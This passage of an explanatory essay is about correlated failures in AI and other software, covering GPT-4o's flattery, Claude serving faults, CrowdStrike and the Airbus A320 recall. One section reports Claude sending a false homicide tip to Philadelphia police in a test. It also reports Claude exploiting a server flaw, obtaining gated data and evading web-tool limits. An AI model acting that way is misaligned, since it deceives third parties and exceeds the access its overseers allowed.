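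That is quick compared with the seven years for which some of TPP's QRISK2 faults persisted. People can see when they are being flattered, and the same change had reached so many of them that they made similar complaints. The fault was also easy to fix because a single edit to the instructions reached every user. But OpenAI had made it harder to recognise by not announcing the update, which it had expected to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had no announced change to connect it with.

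OpenAI did not estimate how much harm the update did in either of its accounts. Many people probably found the flattery merely irritating. But if one in 100,000 of the weekly users made a harmful decision because ChatGPT encouraged it (an invented figure), that would be 5,000 people around the world. One might have stopped a medicine and another picked a quarrel at work, so the harms would have looked like separate mistakes in judgement even though the same fault contributed to all of them.

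### Three faults in Claude

Anthropic had a less obvious problem a few months later. *A postmortem of three recent issues* explains why Claude's answers got worse for some users between August and early September 2025. The faults were in the systems that run the model, so they could change its answers without any new training.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic mistakenly sent about 0.8% of requests for its model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for a new feature that would accept very long inputs, and this degraded the answers. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.

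Routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Suppose a thousand people each send 20 messages, and 16% of messages go to the wrong server and get bad answers. If each message were routed independently, 97% of users would get at least one bad answer, and the average user would get about three. With perfectly sticky routing, 160 people would get 20 bad answers each and 840 would get none. The total number of bad answers is the same, but with sticky routing some users would be sure that Claude was broken, while most would think those users were exaggerating. Anthropic did receive contradictory reports like these.

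On 25 August, a wrong setting on some of Anthropic's servers caused another fault. The setting occasionally gave a high probability to tokens (words or pieces of words) that should almost never appear, so Thai or Chinese characters turned up in English answers and obvious errors turned up in computer code. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

An earlier workaround had hidden the remaining fault. In December 2024, engineers found that on Google's TPU chips the most probable token sometimes disappeared from the list of candidates. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed a defect in the compiler,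 the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The defect sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results.

With this defect, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, depending on factors such as which operations had run just before it. Anthropic confirmed that the defect affected Haiku 3.5 and later received complaints about Opus 3 that fit the pattern. It could not reproduce the defect on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

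Anthropic ran benchmarks before releasing changes and tried them on small groups first, but neither caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change a test score. The company's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which people had seen problems. The three faults produced different symptoms, at different rates, on different hardware. Users began to complain in early August, but the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and Anthropic did not open an investigation until late that month. It declared the incident resolved on 17 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025).

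| Fault | Whom it reached | Time until the company corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | People using GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 5 days |
| Claude's stray characters | A small share of requests to three models | 8 days |
| Claude's missing tokens | Haiku 3.5, and probably Opus 3 | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3 |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, later up to 16% | 30 days, and longer on some platforms |

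Of these four faults at two companies, the one that reached the most users ended soonest, and the one that began by affecting 0.8% of requests lasted longest. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and some faults were harder to resolve than others. But the pattern is what we would expect if companies discover most such faults from complaints, because a change in everyone's answers is easier to notice among the usual complaints than a change in 0.8% of them.

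Model-wide complaints continued in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had faced a wave of complaints earlier in the year, after it quietly made changes to Claude Code that developers said had degraded it.

### A false tip that nobody noticed

All of these faults were discovered because users could see the bad answers. When an AI agent acts on someone else's website, the person who asked for the work may never see the result, and the person who receives it may not know a machine was involved.

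On 18 July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect information about open homicide cases. Claude filled in the form, writing that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing someone who matched the description in the area at the time. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's account, that the site gave no description of the killer.

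The test's rules barred Claude from logging in, creating an account, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive. But they did not forbid it to submit forms, and whoever wrote them presumably did not anticipate a murder inquiry.

The tip did little damage, largely by luck. The police later found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. If it had, a detective might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

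Anthropic found Claude's false homicide tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and published its account two days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they pointed to the victims, grieving families and investigators behind each unsolved case, and said technology companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

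Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. In other cases, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, obtained data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less serious than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed earlier in the year. It attributed most of them to what it calls persistence, a tendency to work around a restriction when Claude cannot finish a task as given. It said it was changing its training to make this less likely, and it switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring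 reliably caught such behaviour.

One false tip is not a correlated failure, and we can't calculate an error rate from it. Without knowing how many pages Claude visited in the test, we can't tell whether such tips occur in one run in a hundred or one in a million. The setting was also unusual, since few customers ask an agent to make up tasks on random websites. Persistence doesn't explain the tip well, because Claude had no restriction to get around.

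However, the same cause could have produced many such tips. The gap in the rules applied to every run of that test, so the same thing could have happened on any page with a form. If Claude had sent one invented tip to each of 50 police departments, each department would have had no more reason to suspect a pattern than a hospital with a single report of a fault that other hospitals have also seen.

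Anthropic was better placed than a pump maker to find the pattern, because its logs recorded what Claude had done on every site. But someone had to search the logs for the right thing. If Anthropic had checked each day for forms Claude had submitted outside the company's own systems, it could have found the tip the next morning, whether Claude had sent one or 50.

### What a shared failure means for an insurer

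Businesses buy insurance against mistakes, including their employees' mistakes. Insurers can afford to sell it because most customers do not claim in the same year, but that may change if many customers rely on one AI model.

Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, and each has a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an error by an AI system. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays out about $100 million a year on average, and about $125 million in the worst year out of 200. Now suppose a tenth of the expected losses come from a shared fault instead. Once in 100 years, on average, a bad update to a popular model causes losses at 1,000 of the firms at once. The average payout is still $100 million a year, but the worst year out of 200 costs about $1.1 billion. An insurer that had set aside only enough for independent losses would be short by nearly $1 billion.

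The insurer could hold more money in reserve and charge for it, cap what it pays for any one event, or exclude AI losses from its policies. An exclusion protects the insurer but leaves the risk with the firms, each of which is less able to bear it than the insurer. To charge a fair price, the insurer has to estimate how often a bad update will happen. As with the pharmacy robot, nobody can estimate that from a few years of experience with models that change every few months.

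A cap on each event requires a definition of a single event. The GPT-4o update would be an easy case, since every affected user had the same version for the same few days. Claude's faults in 2025 would be much harder, because three causes overlapped for about a week on different models and types of chip, and Anthropic could not establish whether one of them had affected Sonnet 4. A firm whose software failed that week could hardly prove which fault was responsible, or whether the model had made one of its ordinary mistakes.

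Insurers would also need to know which of their customers depend on the same model. A firm may not know that its accounting software or customer service provider uses the model. Covering customers of several AI companies would spread the risk of a bad update, because an update to ChatGPT does not change Claude, but it would help less with errors that the companies' models share.

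## Can correlated failures be limited without giving up the lower error rate?

One correction can end a shared fault in every copy of a machine, whereas insurance only spreads the cost. Hospitals have to correct human errors person by person. A year after the heparin deaths in Indianapolis made national news, staff in Los Angeles made the same mistake, because no one can ensure that every pharmacy technician in the country learns from an error made elsewhere.

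### Six thousand aircraft in a weekend

On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising in clear, smooth air between Cancun and Newark when its nose pitched down. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, according to Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), which reprints the US investigators' account. Airbus suspected the software in a computer that helps control the aircraft's pitch. The company said intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need (Fortune, 2025).

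Airlines fixed this software fault faster and more cheaply than they could have trained their pilots out of a bad habit. On 28 November Airbus told them to correct the software before the affected jets flew again, and regulators made this compulsory the same day. The alert covered about 6,000 aircraft, a little over half of the 11,300 in service (The Standard, *Global airlines race to fix Airbus jets US reports little disruption*). Three days later, Airbus (2025) announced that fewer than 100 still needed the work. For most jets, an engineer restored the previous version by cable in two or three hours. The US regulator's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (FAA, 2026) estimated the labour at $255 per aircraft, or $140,250 for about 550 American jets.

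Airbus could move fast because it had an earlier version it trusted and did not wait for proof. In July 2026, *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134*, from the EU's aviation regulator, EASA, still called the malfunction only a "possible contributing factor", but warned that in the worst case the fault could push an aircraft beyond its structural limits.

Dawn's *Airbus says most of its recalled 6,000 A320 jets now modified* (2025) reports that the work slowed because Airbus did not have an up-to-date record of which software version each jet was running and because its first alert listed no serial numbers. At least one large airline also had too few of the devices that load the software, and some older jets needed a new computer. The disruption from the correction was correlated too, since the alert reached every airline at once, on the American Thanksgiving weekend. Colombia's Avianca stopped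 taking bookings for travel until 8 December.

Boeing has been much slower with a fault in some 737 Max jets. In rare circumstances, the automatic flight guidance could disengage when a crew abandons a landing, according to CBS News' *FAA investigates software glitch in some Boeing 737 Max jets*. The fault came to light in 2024, and AirPro News' *Boeing 737 MAX Navigation Glitch Delays Fix Until 2028* (2026) reports that it will not be corrected until 2028. Ostrower (2026), in *Why U.S. airlines balked at adopting Boeing’s latest 737 Max software versions*, reports that it is one of many bugs that have led U.S. airlines to avoid updating their flight management software. If updates introduce new bugs, an airline may reasonably prefer to keep a version whose bugs it already knows.

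A fast correction helps only after somebody finds the fault, which took years with TPP's heart-risk calculator. Until then, the harm depends on how far the fault has spread.

### Releasing changes in stages

In a staged rollout, a company sends a change to a small share of its machines, watches them, and sends it to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. CrowdStrike, which sells security software, already did this with its main program. It says new versions went first to its own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and that customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the small files that tell the program which behaviour is suspicious.

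On 19 July 2024 one of those files made Windows computers crash. It was live for 78 minutes, and more than eight million devices crashed in that time, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. Withdrawing the file did not fix the computers that had already crashed, and it took about ten days for 99% of the affected installations to come back online. A JAMA study cited by Healthcare Brew found network disruptions at 759 hospitals. At Mass General Brigham, the largest health system in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed and staff went back to paper records.

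If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the machines first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of eight million. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists the lack of a staged rollout among its findings. The company now sends new files to successively larger groups of machines, with a waiting period after each, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

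Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had the same gap. Cloudflare says its software releases already went out gradually, while changes to settings reached the whole network in seconds. InfoQ (2026) notes that two such changes, made to improve security or bot detection, caused widespread failures in late 2025. By May 2026 Cloudflare had made gradual release and automatic reversal the default for settings too. Both companies had taken precautions with code that they did not take with data. A hospital that tests a new pump for months but sends a new drug library to every ward overnight runs the same risk.

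In the worked example, the pharmacy robot's shared fault spoils 5,000 doses once in 50 years, an average of 100 a year. If the pharmacy tries each change on a few wards first, and this stops the fault after 5% of those doses, the expected loss from the fault falls to 5 doses a year. The robot's total falls from 120 errors a year to 25, and a year with a fault has 270 errors instead of 5,020. The hospital keeps the low everyday error rate and avoids most of the errors from the rare fault, but useful changes take longer to reach most of its wards.

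Some faults would get through the first stage unnoticed:

- A defect may need a trigger. CrowdStrike's had been in the main program since February 2024, so it had already passed through the company's stages. Several files worked normally before one set it off in July.
- The fault may be too rare. If a change spoils one dose in 50,000, a trial on 5,000 doses has about a 90% chance of finding nothing.
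- People may not recognise the fault. Users in OpenAI's trial liked the version of GPT-4o that flattered them.
- The failure may not come from a change at all. A staged rollout does nothing about a doctor's wrong order, a broken server or a power cut.

### Limiting how far one input can reach

A pharmacy can also divide the work so that no single entry serves every patient. Suppose it kept four tables of drug codes instead of one, each serving a quarter of the wards. A wrong entry would spoil 1,250 doses instead of 5,000. But with four tables kept by separate people, there would be four times as many chances of a wrong entry, so the average number of spoiled doses would not change.

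| Safeguard | Average errors per year | Standard deviation | Errors in a year with a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | about 700 | 5,020 |
| Four separate tables | 120 | about 350 | 1,270 |
| Staged rollout that stops half the faults early | about 73 | about 500 | 270 or 5,020 |
| Staged rollout that stops every fault early | 25 | about 35 | 270 |

Dividing the work is therefore worthwhile mainly if harm grows faster than the number of errors, as when a hospital can treat only so many victims at once. It also multiplies the maintenance. The A320 shows the benefit of a divided fleet. Only about half of the jets had the suspect software, so the others could keep flying while engineers worked on the affected ones.

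A cheaper option may be for the pharmacy to set its robot to stop after the first 200 packets from a newly filled bin until somebody has opened one and identified the tablet. Unlike extra tables, this lowers the average number of errors as well as the spread, because it ends the fault instead of confining it. The check would have caught the mistake when a technician filled the bin from the wrong bottle, but it would not catch a slow fault that affects one packet in a thousand.

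### Checks that have their own information

CrowdStrike checked the faulty file before releasing it. The file contained a rule with 21 inputs, and a program called the Content Validator compared it with a definition that also listed 21. But the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. When it tried to read the 21st, it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows. The check used the same wrong number as the file, like the barcode the nurse had copied from the order.

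CrowdStrike's tests had the same weakness. All 12 automated test cases used a wildcard, an instruction to accept anything, in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. The stress test also accepted any value there. More tests of this kind would have made the company more confident but could not have revealed the fault. CrowdStrike has since added a check that counts the inputs the code actually supplies, and another that stops the software from reading past the end of the list. It also hired two outside firms to review the code.

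In a pharmacy, a scale or a camera could check the tablets themselves instead of their barcode, and a nurse could weigh a child instead of copying the weight from the order. In the beta-factor model, cutting the share of failures common to both checks from 10% to 1% reduces the number of wrong orders that reach patients from 11 to two a year.

Checking the machine's work also produces false alarms, which become a bigger problem as the machine improves. Suppose a scale wrongly rejects one good packet in 1,000, and the robot makes one ordinary error in 50,000. Staff would then see 50 false alarms for every real error, and they would probably learn to dismiss both, as the doctor and pharmacist in San Francisco did.

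### Different suppliers

The faulty CrowdStrike file did not affect computers running Linux or macOS, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*. A hospital with a mixture of systems would have kept some of its screens working. But it would also have had to maintain both systems and train staff on them, and mixing systems creates errors of its own, as when Baxter's older pumps received software meant for the newer ones.

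Suppliers can also depend on the same component without their customers knowing. Two hospital systems from rival companies may both be written in Java, so a flaw in Java affects both.

Buying AI models from several companies protects against one company's bad update but only partly against errors the models share. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* measured a correlation of 0.77 between three models' forecasting errors. At that level, the three are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and adding more models with the same correlation could never raise that above 1.3. On tasks where the correlation is 0.12, three models are worth about 2.4. A buyer who measures the correlation first may find that the money would be better spent on a person.

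### Keeping people on a sample of the work

Pharmacists can check a random sample of doses for faults that appear after the rollout. If they open one packet in 100 and identify the tablet without using the robot's table, a fault will spoil about 100 doses on average before one turns up in the sample. That average is the same whether the fault affects every dose or one in a thousand, but the rarer fault takes much longer to find. A hospital that gives a million doses a year would need 10,000 checks, or about 167 hours of work if each takes a minute.

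This comparison fails if the pharmacist looks up the right answer in the system under test. The pharmacist also cannot detect a wrong order without going back to the patient's chart, which takes far longer than a minute.

Another reason to keep people working is that staff who sometimes pick drugs or examine patients unaided may cope better in an outage. At Kobe's error rates, a hospital that picked 1% of its million doses by hand would have only about one extra wrong dose a year. Manual practice would do more harm in driving. If people had driven 1% of Waymo's 271.3 million miles, there would have been about 10 injury crashes on those miles instead of two, based on Waymo's own comparison.

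The evidence that practice preserves skill is weak. The Polish endoscopists still did some colonoscopies without AI, but their detection rate on those fell. The Norwegian study found no clear loss. Inattention may have caused the Polish drop, and if so, doctors may need feedback on what they missed as well as days without the software.

### Pooling reports to find identical cases

An office that collected reports from every hospital would receive all six scattered reports in the earlier example. If the office normally receives one such report a month, it would receive six or more in a month by chance about once in 140 years.

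However, the office would have to watch many kinds of report. If it watched 1,000, each with an average of one a month, chance alone would produce a cluster of six about every seven weeks. Investigating these clusters would cost money, but an office that learned to ignore them would miss the ones with a common cause. Including the software version in reports makes the investigation easier, because six cases on one version are more suspicious than six on different versions.

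In aviation, a single well-investigated report can prompt action across many aircraft. Investigators had the JetBlue aircraft's flight recorders and sent its control computers to their manufacturer for examination, and within a month Airbus had acted on thousands of jets. The EASA directive also calls for reports of similar faults in parts it does not cover. Investigators have much less evidence to work with when an infusion pump fails, as Baxter's missed alarm showed.

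### When the correction can't wait

Most of these remedies slow changes down, including urgent corrections. Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, for the Associated Press, that organisations are racing to patch security flaws found by AI tools, and that the patching can itself cause glitches. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and the urgent updates led to some limited outages and delays.

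Their report followed a week of failures at large organisations.

| Date in November 2026 | Organisation | What failed | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft | Email and workplace tools | A hidden defect in an earlier network fix |
| 13 | FAA | All US departures, for over four hours | A malfunction in its network |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | Payments, which were delayed | A software bug |
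| 17 | Apple | App Store, Apple Music and AppleCare | An internal update |
| 17 | National Security Agency | An internal network for classified information | Scheduled maintenance |

United Airlines and Marriott also had technical failures that week. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that criminals had caused them. The companies also denied any link or cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage. Officials have tied only the National Security Agency's outage to the race to patch. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems did "not come back up" after the PHP updates.

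Whether seven failures in a week could plausibly be a coincidence depends on how common such failures are. If they happened independently at an average of one a week, at least seven would occur in the same week about once in 230 years. At an average of three a week, this would happen about every seven months. Journalists also report small outages more readily after a large one, so the count for that week is probably more complete than for others. The cluster alone is therefore weak evidence against the denials.

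Caution has limits too. A staged release in July would probably not have caught the defect behind Microsoft's outage, which hit 74 countries (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*). According to Microsoft (2026), the defect affected only a configuration that its email service used, so ordinary Windows computers could not have revealed it. It caused the outage when three normal conditions coincided: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Teams traffic had moved to the email servers, and North American use was at its peak.

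Waiting can also be the more dangerous choice. Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital group has 10,000 computers and an urgent security patch. There is a 1% chance that the patch is faulty and crashes every computer that installs it, and attackers break into 0.1% of unpatched computers a day. If the group patches every computer at once, there is a 99% chance that none crash and a 1% chance that all of them do, for an average of 100 crashes. If it patches 5% of the computers and waits ten days, it should expect, on average, five crashes and about 95 break-ins.

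The totals are the same, but a break-in can expose patients' records, while a crashed computer usually needs only repair. On the other hand, losing all 10,000 computers at once could close the hospitals. Staging may also help attackers. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it closes, so they could learn the flaw from the first stage's patch and attack computers in the later stages.

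A shorter wait avoids much of this conflict. CrowdStrike's file crashed computers soon after they received it, so a first stage of one hour would probably have exposed the fault. For the hospital group, an hour's delay would allow fewer than 0.5 break-ins on average. But a wait that short would not have exposed Microsoft's defect, which lay dormant for about four months.
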